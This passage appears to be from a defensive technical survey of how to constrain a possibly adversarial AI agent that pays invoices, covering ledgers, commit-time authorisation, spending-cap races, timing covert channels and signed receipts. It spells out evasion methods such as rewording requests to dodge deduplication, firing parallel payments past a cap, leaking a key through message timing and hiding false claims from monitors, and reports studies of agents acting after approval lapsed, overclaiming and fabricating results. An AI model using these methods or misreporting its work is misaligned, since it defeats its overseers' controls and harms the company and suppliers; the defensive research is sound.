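The proof assumes that the service doesn't support keys and that no maximum delay is known. If the maximum is known and short, waiting works. With a delay of 90 seconds in Li's simulator, waiting two minutes raised exactly-once success to 99%. With delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour gave only 84%, while keys that Li's software attached automatically gave 94% without the wait.

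Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule for retries. A retry is justified if the original key still protects it, or if the evidence proves that the first attempt has ended without an effect and can't have one later. A bank statement with no payment on it proves neither, and the agent's own claim that the payment failed is even weaker evidence.

### The wrapper against an adversarial executor

Mansoor and colleagues designed their wrapper for an honest agent, and an adversarial executor can easily bypass it. The wrapper sends the first attempt of any call immediately and checks for an earlier result only after an unclear response. An adversary can therefore pay twice by making two separate calls, even if the bank answered the first one clearly.

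The idempotency key gives some protection against repeated requests. The wrapper computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the contents of the request and the current time interval. If the adversary repeats the same call within one interval, the key is the same and the bank can ignore the repeat. But the adversary writes the contents of the request, so if there is a note field, it can get a different key by changing "March invoice" to "Invoice, March". Waiting for the next interval also produces a different key.

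The company could repair the wrapper by checking before every payment and deriving the key from the approval. Adding a record of approvals would turn this into the ledger that Xu and colleagues describe. The check still helps to find out what happened to a payment whose reply was lost, if it reads the bank's own records.

Even with the ledger, an adversary can ask the manager to approve the same payment again. A message saying "the payment to this supplier timed out, please approve it once more" may sound reasonable. If the manager agrees, the company has two genuine confirmations, and the ledger will correctly allow two payments. The approval service should refuse a second request for any invoice with a payment under way or completed. If the first payment failed, a person can confirm this with the bank and close the old approval before granting another.

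### What these protections need

The company must record a payment as under way, in a ledger that survives restarts, before it contacts the bank. If it records the payment afterwards, a crash between the two steps leaves no trace of it. The agent's own saved state is a poor substitute for this ledger. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested how five agent frameworks continue after an interruption. When Khan forcibly killed the program, LangGraph repeated work it had already recorded as done. CrewAI also repeated completed steps, although its documentation claimed otherwise.

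Restoring the ledger from an old backup would make used approvals look unused. Xu and colleagues assume this never happens. A company that restores a backup should compare it with the bank's records before letting the agent make any payments.

**A service that honours the key for long enough.** Jena and Dalal warn that a client can't assume a server will respect a key unless the server's documentation says so. Even services that do respect keys forget them:

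| Service | How long a key lasts |
|---|---|
| Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* | 30 minutes |
| Stripe, older version of its interface | At least 24 hours |
| Lead Bank's *Idempotent Requests* | 48 hours |

After that, the old key can start a new payment. The invoice company's bookkeeper checks the bank only every three days, so all three periods could end before anybody notices a problem. The ledger should stop resending before the key expires and pass the case to a person. If a service doesn't honour keys, the ledger can still limit the company to one attempt, but a supplier may sometimes go unpaid until somebody looks into it.

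The ledger needs a definition of "the same action". If the definition is too narrow, an adversary can make a repeat look new by changing an irrelevant detail, and if it is too broad, the ledger will treat two genuine invoices for 2,400 as one. Xu and colleagues tested their rules on 324 pairs of calls that had the same effect and 324 pairs that didn't. Rules written for each tool reduced the share of repeats that passed as new from 13.9% to 0.9%, and never treated two different actions as the same. Zheng and colleagues propose using a language model to compare actions, which would avoid writing rules for each tool, but they haven't tested this and acknowledge that an adversary might fool the model.

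The invoice agent's tools are narrow enough for fixed rules.

| Tool | What identifies the action | What happens to a repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | The company's own invoice number, plus an instalment number if it pays in parts | The ledger returns the earlier result |
| Request approval | The same invoice and instalment numbers | The service returns the earlier answer |
| Send email | The invoice number and the purpose, such as "payment notice" | The mail service doesn't send it |
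| Read invoices; look up vendors | Nothing, since a repeat changes no record | The runtime limits the number of calls |

The ledger checks a payment's payee and amount against the approved values, but they aren't part of the payment's identity. If they were, an adversary could make a second payment look new by changing the amount by a cent. An email's text can't be part of its identity either, because an adversary can reword the same notice endlessly.

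These rules depend on each debt having a single invoice number. If a dishonest supplier sends one bill twice and the company registers it as two invoices, the ledger will show two separate debts, so somebody has to check for duplicate bills when they arrive. The ledger also doesn't count payments made outside it. If the agent emails a clerk to request a manual transfer of the 2,400, the clerk has to enter it in the same ledger before sending the money.

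## Timing, order and delay

At ten, a manager approves a payment of 2,400. At eleven, the warehouse reports that the goods arrived damaged, and the manager withdraws the approval. At noon, the invoice agent submits the payment, relying on the approval it read at ten. The call has the right payee, amount and format, and the company hasn't paid this invoice before. The payment goes through unless some component rechecks the approval at noon.

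An adversarial executor chooses when to make each call. It can wait until a record changes in its favour, send many calls at once, or keep the software busy without ever finishing the job. It can also encode information in the timing of harmless calls.

### The gap between checking and acting

A program that checks a condition and then acts on it can go wrong if the condition changes in between. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. Agents are prone to it because the model takes time to process one result and generate the next call, and usually nothing stops the data from changing during that time.

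Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of this fault in agents. They took the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark that covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, and removed the prompt-injection tasks and those with only one tool call, which left 66. They marked a task as vulnerable if an early call read something, such as a calendar, and a later call assumed it hadn't changed. By this test, 56 of the 66 were vulnerable. Nobody attacked the tasks, so the count shows only that most tasks with several steps leave an opening for an attack.

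They tried three defences on an agent based on GPT-4o.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the user's request to discourage checking first and acting later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
| State monitoring | A model lists risky pairs of tools beforehand, and software stops the agent when it is about to complete a pair | Caught 25% of vulnerable cases in the benchmark's own sequences of calls, and 14% in the agent's real plans |
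| Tool fusing | Software joins a risky pair into one call | The average gap in messaging tasks fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three in place, the share of runs containing the fault fell from 12% to 8%. Across 66 tasks, that is a drop from about eight runs to about five, which could easily be chance. It is also unclear how the 12% figure relates to the 55 vulnerable plans.

Tool fusing did best and would prevent many accidents. But it still leaves a 0.07-second gap in which another program can change a record, and an adversary who can try repeatedly may hit that gap. Prompt rewriting does nothing against an adversarial executor, because it ignores its instructions.

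Later papers describe the same fault in agents that operate a screen. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes a browser agent that chooses an action from a captured view of a web page. If the page changes before the agent acts, the action hits a different target. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026) describes a case where the check is the model's reading of a screenshot and the use is a mouse click at fixed coordinates, which lands on whatever is there by then.

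The invoice company never relied on the agent's checks, so the gap that matters is between its own components. Suppose the monitor approves a payment to a vendor reference, and the bank service looks up the account number a moment later. If a supplier edits the vendor record in between, the money goes to an account that nobody checked. The monitor should therefore look up the account number itself and put it in the signed message. But somebody may then correct a false account number after the monitor has signed the message, which would still contain the false one. To catch this, the bank service has to check that the record hasn't changed since the monitor read it.

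### Authority that lapses before the effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes a general rule called commit-time authorisation. The service that makes a change must find a complete and current justification for it at the commit, which is the last point at which the system can withhold the effect. The check and the change must also be atomic, meaning that nothing else can happen between them.

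A full justification has five parts.

| Part | What the service checks | For the payment of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Somebody with authority approved this exact effect and hasn't withdrawn the approval | The manager's approval still stands at noon |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The account number and purchase order are the ones the manager saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The warehouse has inspected the goods |
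| Binding | The request matches what the person approved | The payee, amount and invoice number are the same |
| Eligibility | The route by which the request arrived is still open | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

All five parts have to belong to the same approval. Suppose one manager approves the payment against version 7 of the purchase order, and a buyer then revises the order to version 8. A second manager approves the payment against version 8 but later withdraws that approval. The first approval is still live and version 8 is current, so a service that checks each part separately finds nothing wrong, even though no live approval covers version 8. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring each piece of evidence to identify the justification it belongs to.

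A machine-checked proof shows that a service following the rule never commits an effect without a valid justification. The proof assumes that the policy lists every relevant fact, that every effect passes through the service, and that the check and the change happen as one atomic step. If the company leaves the warehouse inspection out of the policy, the service will pay for damaged goods.

The problem occurs in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. In one of these, a person approved running a script, and OpenClaw ran it after its contents had changed. In the other twelve, the approval never covered what the product did. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection is weak evidence of how common the fault is in other products.

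Santos-Grueiro tested whether models notice that their authority has gone, using 18 tasks with system prompts that permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through each run, the test software withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. In each run, the agent either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with an unauthorised change when nothing outside the model prevented it.

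| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because its provider refused some of the requests. A timely notice nearly always stopped the three strongest models. The status tool helped only when the model used it after the change, which GPT-5.6 Sol did in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Without a signal, agents could not see some of the changes. Their ordinary tools could have revealed 14 of the 36, but Sonnet still went ahead in nine of those.

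LangChain's approval feature, for example, pauses the agent until a person answers, then runs the approved call without rechecking anything or consulting the model again. In tests where the facts changed during the pause, all 28 unauthorised writes went through. When Santos-Grueiro added a check before the tool and another in the service that stored the data, all 28 failed.

Ordinary measures of success can miss the fault. In a customer-service benchmark, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the agent's permission just before it was due to change a customer's record. Four models made the change anyway in all twelve of their runs, and the official scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only the final database.

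### When two services hold the facts

An atomic check is simple if one database holds both the approval and the payment record, but the invoice company keeps them in separate services. The bank service can query the approval service to check that the approval is still valid, but the manager may withdraw it between the check and the payment. A second check shortens this gap but does not close it.

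Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, a short-lived permit for one exact effect:

1. The approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation for this payment, which expires after, say, one second.
2. The bank service checks the expiry time and the facts it holds itself.
3. The bank service marks the reservation as used and records the payment as under way, in one atomic step. It then sends the payment.

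If the manager withdraws the approval during that second, the payment may still go out. The company accepts this risk because the delay has a known maximum, which is the lifetime of the reservation plus any error in the two services' clocks. That maximum applies only to the bank service's record of the payment. The bank may take longer to act, and the company can't control that.

A shorter lifetime reduces the risk but makes more legitimate requests fail. When cloud machines handled sixteen simultaneous requests to different records, about 95% to 97% finished within a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and nearly all finished within 300 milliseconds. Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose monitor added less than one millisecond on average compared with a purpose-built check, while the whole path took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

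The larger problem is listing too many premises. If an approval depends on the whole vendor record, a new telephone number will block the payment. In the LangChain tests, changing a field that the agent had never read caused three or four refusals for each model. For a payment, the company should list only the account number and the purchase order as premises.

An agent that is refused permission for one action can still continue its task if it has an approved alternative. In one set of programming tasks, agents had instructions to publish to a separately approved test site if they lost permission to publish to the main one. When that permission was withdrawn without notice, the three strongest models published to the test site in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the other.

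No check can reverse an effect after the commit. If the bank has moved the 2,400, withdrawing the approval won't bring it back, and the company has to ask the supplier for a refund. An email that has revealed confidential prices can't be undone either, and Santos-Grueiro's guarantee excludes information that has already leaked. *Guarded Commits* (2026) therefore checks human approval at the irreversible step, which in its programming example is merging new code into a protected branch. For the invoice company, that step is when the bank service hands a payment to the bank. If managers want more time to change their minds, the company can hold large payments for an hour and then check the approval.

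### An action that differs from the approved one

An approval can also fail because the person approved an inaccurate description of the action. Weng (2026) points out in *What You Approve Is What Executes* that a coding agent writes the summary its approver reads, so a compromised agent can describe a harmless action and run a different one. Rechecking the approval just before execution doesn't help, since the approver never withdrew it.

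*Approval Laundering* (2026) describes two ways to get an action past the approver other than the one they meant to allow. In the first, the request already contains the harmful action when the approver sees it, but the screen omits or misdescribes it. In the second, something changes after the approval, so the same request has a different effect. Santos-Grueiro collected advisories of both kinds. One example of the first kind is a command with arguments that never appeared on the approval screen.

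Weng's remedy is an analysis program that extracts the facts from the action itself. It shows the approver every security-relevant fact it can reliably find and marks as high-risk anything it can't classify. This suits the pay tool, whose three fields have fixed meanings. It would be much less useful for shell commands, which no program can fully analyse, so approvers could see many vague warnings. Weng presents the system as a proof of concept.

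The invoice company can tie an approval to one exact payment as follows:

1. The monitor writes the message in canonical form, with the account number, amount, invoice number and purchase order version.
2. The approval service shows the manager these values.
3. When the manager agrees, the service stores the approval with a digest of the message. A digest is a short code that a program computes from a text, and in practice any change to the text gives a different one.
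4. The bank service computes the digest of the message it is about to act on and refuses the payment if the two codes differ.

The digest protects only what is in the message. The manager may also have relied on a phone call or an attached photograph of the goods, and the company must record those facts separately if the payment depends on them.

### Ten payments that read the same total

An adversary can also get past a limit by sending several calls at once. Suppose the invoice agent has spent 4,000 of its daily cap of 5,000. It then sends ten payments of 1,000 at once, each for a different invoice. Each payment is within the approval limit, so no person reviews them.

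1. The monitor handles the ten calls in parallel. For each, it reads the day's total, which is 4,000.
2. It adds 1,000 and gets 5,000, which is within the cap, so it allows all ten.
3. The bank service sends 10,000, and the day's spending reaches 14,000.

Every comparison was correct for the total the monitor read, but the monitor updated that total only after the payments. A test that sends one payment at a time would never reveal this fault. The same attack works on any running total, including the 30-day total for each vendor that is used to stop an agent from splitting a payment.

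Reserving the amount before the call prevents this. Let S be the money already spent today, R the money reserved for payments under way, a the new amount and C the cap. The ledger allows the payment only if

S + R + a ≤ C

and, if so, adds a to R in the same atomic step. No other call can read the totals between the comparison and the addition. The first of the ten payments gives 4,000 + 0 + 1,000 = 5,000, so the ledger reserves 1,000. The second gives 4,000 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 6,000, so the ledger refuses it, and it refuses the other eight for the same reason. When the bank confirms the first payment, the ledger moves 1,000 from R to S, and their sum remains 5,000. Since only the guarded step can raise the sum, no number of parallel calls can take it past the cap.

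*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same method to limit how many tokens an agent consumes. Its gateway reserves the largest number of tokens a model call could use, makes the call, records the actual use and releases the rest. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place. After a timeout, the invoice company should likewise keep the 1,000 reserved until the bank's records show what happened. An adversary can exploit this by starting payments that never complete, so that the day's allowance stays reserved and honest suppliers have to wait. This delay is usually a smaller loss than exceeding the cap by 9,000.

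Santos-Grueiro's load tests support the use of an atomic step, although the step in those tests protected a record's version number, not a spending total. In each test on cloud machines, sixteen clients tried to change the same record at once. This was repeated 600 times, and exactly one client succeeded each time.

An adversary can also exploit the time at which the cap resets. If the total returns to zero at midnight, the agent can spend 5,000 at 23:59 and another 5,000 two minutes later. Applying the cap to the total for the past 24 hours prevents this.

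### Delay and exhaustion

If an agent pays an invoice late, the company can lose a discount or a delivery. The deadline alarm for unpaid invoices detects the late payment even if the agent never reports a problem. But the agent may also be spending money while it delays, because companies usually pay for every token a model reads or writes.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, looked for endless loops in the public code of 6,549 agent projects. Their tool searched for paths that could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. It flagged 74 cases, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. The most common causes were:

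- retrying after an error with no limit on attempts (17 cases)
- making tool calls for as long as the model asked for them (16 cases)
- letting several agents talk to each other with no limit on turns (14 cases)

In one of Nvidia's example assistants, the code called the model again whenever it got an empty answer and added a line to the conversation each time, so every attempt cost more than the last. Of the 68 loops, 65 could lead to large bills for model use. The affected projects are under 1% of those searched, but the tool finds only loops visible in the source code, so the true share may be higher.

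Most agent frameworks offer a limit on turns, but Hou and colleagues found that developers left it out, set it badly or put it in the wrong place. For example, a ten-turn limit on one agent achieves little if an outer loop keeps restarting that agent. Many loops had an exit that the model's output had to trigger, and an adversarial executor would never trigger it. The tool runtime should therefore enforce limits on calls, tokens and time for the whole task, and a restart shouldn't reset them.

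Outsiders can make an agent expensive to run without creating an endless loop. The model normally processes the whole conversation again on every call, so a supplier's invoice with 30,000 tokens of padding adds 600,000 tokens over the next 20 calls. Chen and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind on customer-service and similar tasks, using Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack, the unprotected agent used 179,400 tokens. The table shows how many tokens the agent used under the strongest version of each attack, with and without their defense.

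| Attack | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Padding in up to four tool results | 274,700 | 212,800 |
| One enormous tool result | 912,800 | At most 219,300 |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,300 | 207,200 |

Their system gives each part of a task one allowance of tokens. Retrying, restarting or renaming the agent doesn't renew it. An interrupted part can continue only by drawing on a shared reserve, which the system never refills. Under attack, the agent completed 55–64% of tasks with this reserve and 21–31% without it.

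The protection worked very well against enormous results but saved only 5.1% against false timeouts. It also reduced task completion. Under the strongest padding attack, the protected agent completed 43% of its tasks, compared with 57% for the unprotected one. A company that sets a tight limit accepts that some work will be left undone when somebody interferes.

In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls only what the tools return. Their token limit should also hold if the executor agent is itself adversarial, because the agent can't change the ledger or get around the gateway. But the agent could use up all its tokens without paying anyone, so the company needs the deadline alarm as well.

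### Timing as a code

An agent can leak a secret through the timing of messages that reveal nothing themselves. Suppose the invoice agent has read a 256-bit secret key. It can send suppliers only a standard payment notice, so it can't write the key in an email. A dishonest supplier has agreed on a code with the adversary:

1. They divide each period of 16 minutes into 16 slots of one minute.
2. In each period, the agent sends one true and harmless notice, and chooses the slot.
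3. The supplier notes the slot. One choice out of 16 carries 4 bits, because 2⁴ = 16.
4. After 64 notices, the supplier has 64 × 4 = 256 bits, which is the whole key.

In general, n calls with k possible slots each carry n × log₂ k bits. The example takes 1,024 minutes, or about 17 hours. With one-second slots, it would take about 17 minutes, provided the messages arrived promptly. A supplier might find it odd to receive 64 notices in a day, but an outsider who runs one of the agent's tools may see that many calls in an hour.

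The order of messages can carry information too. Five payments can go out in 5! = 120 different orders, so their order can encode nearly 7 bits. The runtime can remove this choice by sorting each batch by invoice number before sending it.

**Fixed time windows** reduce the information an agent can send through timing. If the runtime holds all notices and releases them on the hour, the supplier can't tell which of the 16 slots the agent chose. The agent can still choose whether to send a notice. With at most one notice an hour, this choice carries one bit an hour, so sending the key takes 256 hours, or nearly 11 days.

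Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, measured several defences against timing channels. Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the channel open. Releasing messages at a constant pace closed it in the test, while random delays only reduce how much it can carry. Metere built both the defence and the attacks for a company that develops the system, and ran 20 trials for each setting, so a cleverer encoding might leak more. Metere also accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending a message or staying silent. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, likewise conclude that a system can't remove timing channels completely. They recommend time windows and rate limits in their untested design for an agent operating system.

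**Rate limits** slow down a leak but don't hide the slot each notice is sent in. If the agent can send a supplier only ten notices a day, it can leak at most 40 bits a day through the 16 slots, so the full key takes a week. If the company replaces its keys more often than that, the stolen key would be useless. Rate limits also delay notices to suppliers with many invoices.

These measures are worth adding only after the company has closed the easier routes, such as free text in emails and payment amounts the agent can choose.

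Time windows also bring back the problem of checking too early. With hourly release, a message waits half an hour on average, and a payment that the monitor allowed at 10:01 goes out at 11:00. By then, the manager may have withdrawn the approval or someone may have changed the vendor record. The bank service has to check both again at 11:00, and the ledger has to keep the amount reserved until then.

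## False reports of what was done

The reference monitor doesn't check the invoice agent's closing report, so an adversarial executor can make only permitted payments and still do harm by describing them falsely. The harm occurs when a person, a program or another agent relies on the description.

### What a report can get wrong

| False report | Example | Decision that may rely on it |
|---|---|---|
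| An action that never happened | The agent lists a payment it didn't make | The bookkeeper dismisses the supplier's reminder |
| An action left out | The agent doesn't mention 900 paid to a stranger | Nobody asks the bank to recall the money |
| A wrong result | The agent gives the day's total as 2,140 when it was 3,140 | A manager releases the next batch of payments |
| A false reason | The agent writes that a supplier offered a discount for early payment | A manager approves more early payments |
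| A false claim of success | The agent writes that it has finished the whole task | The next agent marks every invoice as closed |
| A false claim of failure | The agent writes that a completed payment timed out | A manager approves the payment again |

Most research on false reports is about overstated success. *MCAIR* (2026) judges whether the agent completed the task and whether its final report claims that it did, and it calls the agent unfaithful when the report claims a completion that didn't happen. This definition doesn't cover an agent that finishes the work but doesn't claim it. A company that pays invoices has to worry about both cases, because a false claim of failure can lead to a second payment, just as a lost reply can.

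A false claim of failure can also spoil finished work. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes how agents damage correct work after somebody wrongly tells them it contains a mistake. In some tasks, the work came from a teammate. If the invoice agent falsely tells the next agent that the vendor records are corrupt, the next agent may damage correct records while trying to repair them.

False reports can also travel up a chain of agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without checking them.

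### Mistakes and lies

Smyth and colleagues measured false reports without judging whether the agents meant to deceive. They gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and compared each final report with the record of tool calls. The test was lenient because it counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to that file.

In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with either a false claim or no mention of the gap ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that made false claims missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The researchers designed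 the five jobs to demand thorough reading after simpler ones failed to bring out the behaviour, so these rates don't carry over to tasks like paying invoices.

The cause of a false report is often hard to determine. In one test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, an agent handled a refund for a customer who had an internal risk flag. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it must not reveal the flag, but then revealed it to the customer and afterwards reported that it had not. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a mismatch between claim and action. The transcript is consistent with confusion as well as dishonesty. Smyth and colleagues suggest another explanation for overclaiming, though they didn't test it. Training may reward reports that look complete, so that the model overclaims out of something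 closer to habit.

For a false report, a threat model only needs to list the false statement, the decision that relies on it and the evidence that could contradict it. It doesn't need to establish whether the agent lied or made a mistake. A bookkeeper who reads that every supplier has been paid makes the same decision whether the agent lied or miscounted, and the same bank statement would show the error.

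The cause of a false report matters to somebody trying to repair the model. It also affects how to read test results, because accidental errors aren't designed to avoid detection. A check that catches 90% of accidental errors might catch far fewer false reports from an adversary who knows how the check works.

### What agents report when a tool fails

False reports often follow a failed tool call. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) studies this in a purpose-built testbed with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The testbed has eight tools and 30 tasks, each with a known answer and another way to reach it if a tool fails. The researchers caused nine types of fault, including timeouts, refused permission and truncated results. They ran four agents three times on each suitable combination of task and fault, for a total of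 2,100 runs.

| Agent | Fabricated answer | Honest failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

The four agents recovered correctly in 19% to 68% of runs and ended with a confident fabrication in 6% to 26%. None of them is among the strongest current models, and stronger models may fabricate less often. Haiku got nearly as many answers right as DeepSeek but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model that recovers well won't necessarily admit when it fails.

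The type of fault affected fabrication more than the choice of model did. Agents usually admitted that they couldn't get the data when a tool refused access, but 38.3% of runs ended in fabrication when a tool returned only part of the data. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table and reported their sum, 32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually 48,750. To check that the partial data was responsible, the researchers replaced it with a plain refusal and kept everything else the same. Fabrication fell from 35.2% to 16.0%.

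Kaynar and colleagues also tested a second, stronger model that supervises the agent once an error has appeared. Before the agent submits its answer, the supervisor's software runs up to four checks:

1. Does at least one of the main values in the answer appear in a tool's output?
2. If the answer contains no value to check, can the agent restate it with one?
3. If the answer is a total, average or count, does recalculating it from the retrieved data give the same number?
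4. Does the answer address the original question? A language model judges this one.

An agent whose answer fails the supervisor's check gets one chance to revise it. With the supervisor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. But on truncated data, fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The truncated data came with no error message, so the supervisor never intervened in 224 of those 324 runs. Checking the answer against the tool's output wouldn't help much either, because if the tool returns only half the rows, a sum of those rows matches its output.

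An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication to 13.7% overall but did not reduce it when results were truncated, and an adversarial executor would ignore the instruction. The invoice company can do better by changing the invoice reader to return the number of invoices that should be in the list. Ordinary software can then detect when some are missing.

### A booking that nobody confirmed

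A false statement can also become the basis for the agent's next action. Baek and colleagues asked an agent to book flights on a test website and add them to the user's calendar. One run went as follows:

1. The agent clicked "Pay". The tool's reply told it to take a snapshot of the page to see what had changed, but the agent only waited.
2. The agent wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. No such message appears in the tool's output.
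3. The next snapshot still showed the payment form and the "Pay" button.
4. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation details.
5. It created two events in a real Google calendar, with flight numbers, a reservation number and the status "confirmed".
6. It told the user that the booking was complete.

Anyone who checked the final message against the calendar would have found that they agreed, because the agent wrote both. A check is useful only if it uses evidence that the agent can't create. A "payment sent" email from the invoice agent to a supplier is therefore not evidence of a payment.

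In another run, an agent wrote in a welcome email that it had attached the employee handbook. The email had no attachment, and the agent had noted earlier that it couldn't add one. The institutes found these cases by reading a tenth of the transcripts and then looking for similar behaviour in others, so they don't report how often it occurs.

### What a receipt records

A receipt is a record of a tool call, written and signed by a component outside the agent. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a minimal receipt with six fields.

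| Field | For a payment | False report it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique number for this call | A claim that cites a call that never ran |
| Tool | Pay | An approval request described as a payment |
| Digest of the arguments | A code computed from the payee, amount and invoice number | A payment reported with a different amount |
| Digest of the result | A code computed from the bank's reply | An altered copy of the reply |
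| Time | When the call ran | Last week's payment presented as today's |
| Signature | A code that requires a secret key | A receipt that the agent wrote itself |

A digest can confirm a value that somebody already has, but nobody can read the value from it. Software that uses the amount an agent paid must therefore store the amount as well. Including the amount makes the receipts more useful but also more sensitive. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that logs of this kind can retain confidential content, and recommends limits on access and storage time.

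The signature has to cover every field the company relies on. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) adds the number of results and key facts, such as an email's sender, to the receipt. The published signature formula covers neither, although Basu writes that changing the number would invalidate the signature. Anyone who can edit the stored receipts could therefore change three results to five without invalidating the signature. The digest of the result would expose the change only if the company had kept the original output.

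An agent's transcript can't replace a signed receipt, because the agent can put fake tool calls in it, as OpenAI's agents did during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The key that signs receipts must be out of the agent's reach. Basu's system uses the same secret key to make and check signatures, so any program that can check a receipt could also forge one. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) instead uses a pair of keys, and the key that checks signatures can't make them.

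The value of a signed receipt also depends on who holds the signing key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that in several existing designs, the company running the agent, or a program on its side, holds the key. A receipt signed this way is enough to catch a lying agent, but it wouldn't convince a supplier who suspects the company. A faulty runtime could also sign a receipt for a payment that the bank never made. A confirmation signed by the bank would be better evidence in both cases.

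### Matching claims to receipts

Basu's system, NabaOS, asks the agent to help with the matching:

1. The tool runtime runs the call and signs a receipt. It gives the agent the result and the receipt's identifier.
2. The agent writes its answer. It labels each factual claim by type and cites a receipt.
3. The checking software finds the receipt and verifies its signature.
4. The software applies a test that depends on the type of claim. A claim taken directly from a tool must agree with the receipt's count and facts. A claim that a search found nothing needs a receipt with zero results. For an inference, the facts behind it must appear in a receipt, and for an outside source, a receipt must show that the agent fetched it.
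5. The user sees the answer with a trust label, from "fully verified" to "ungrounded".

Maxwell's system relies on a separate program between the agent and its tools, not on the agent's labels. The program signs the receipts and keeps the signing key away from both the agent and the tools. It distinguishes four outcomes: the call succeeded, the tool reported an error, the tool rejected the call before running it, or the tool crashed partway through. Only a successful call can support a claim that the agent did something. When the agent writes a reply, a small language model picks out claims of completed actions. Ordinary software then checks the kind, number and targets of the claimed actions against the receipts.

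| | NabaOS | Epistemic Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The agent's runtime | A separate program between agent and tools |
| How it finds claims | Mostly from the agent's own labels | A small language model reads the reply |
| Main test | 1,800 written scenarios | 250 prepared cases |
| False reports caught | 91% | 96.72% |
| True reports wrongly flagged | 4% | 10.16% |
| Test with live tool calls | None reported | 60 cases: 96.15% caught, 38.24% wrongly flagged |

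The two main tests used different cases and different definitions of a false report, so the figures don't show which system is better. Basu's overall rate is also uncertain. The test had equal numbers of six types of false claim, and their detection rates average 87%, ranging from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls. Checking whether a receipt exists is an exact operation, so the software probably missed the remaining invented calls earlier, when it was working out what the answer claimed.

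In Maxwell's main test, 100 of the 250 cases came from conversations without tools, so they tested whether the system recognises a claim but not whether it can match one to a receipt. The live test is small but more informative. The system caught 25 of 26 false reports but also flagged 13 of 34 true ones. Of those 13, seven said that the agent had tried something and failed, and six involved tool names the system didn't know. Receipts clearly helped, since the system flagged 38.24% of true reports with them and 70.59% without them.

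An adversarial executor could exploit the part of each system that interprets language. Basu acknowledges that an agent trained to deceive could label an inference as a direct result. Maxwell's system skips quotations and conditional sentences because they don't normally claim that the agent has done something. An adversary might therefore put a false claim inside a quotation.

The invoice company can avoid interpreting language altogether. The runtime can write the list of payments from its own receipts, and the approval screen and the next agent can use only that list. If managers also want the agent's account, the agent can fill in a form with an invoice number, payee and amount for each payment, and software can match those entries exactly against the runtime's list.

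### Twelve claims and eleven receipts

Suppose the agent's form lists twelve payments and the runtime holds eleven receipts for successful ones. The company matches each claimed payment to a receipt by invoice number, then compares the payee and amount. Each receipt can support only one claim, since otherwise the agent could report one payment twice without being caught. Ten of the twelve claims match a receipt.

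| | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Payments the agent claims | 12 | 4,000 |
| Receipts | 11 | 4,000 |
| Claims that match a receipt | 10 | 3,100 |
| Claims without a receipt | 12 − 10 = 2 | 400 + 500 = 900 |
| Receipts without a claim | 11 − 10 = 1 | 900 |

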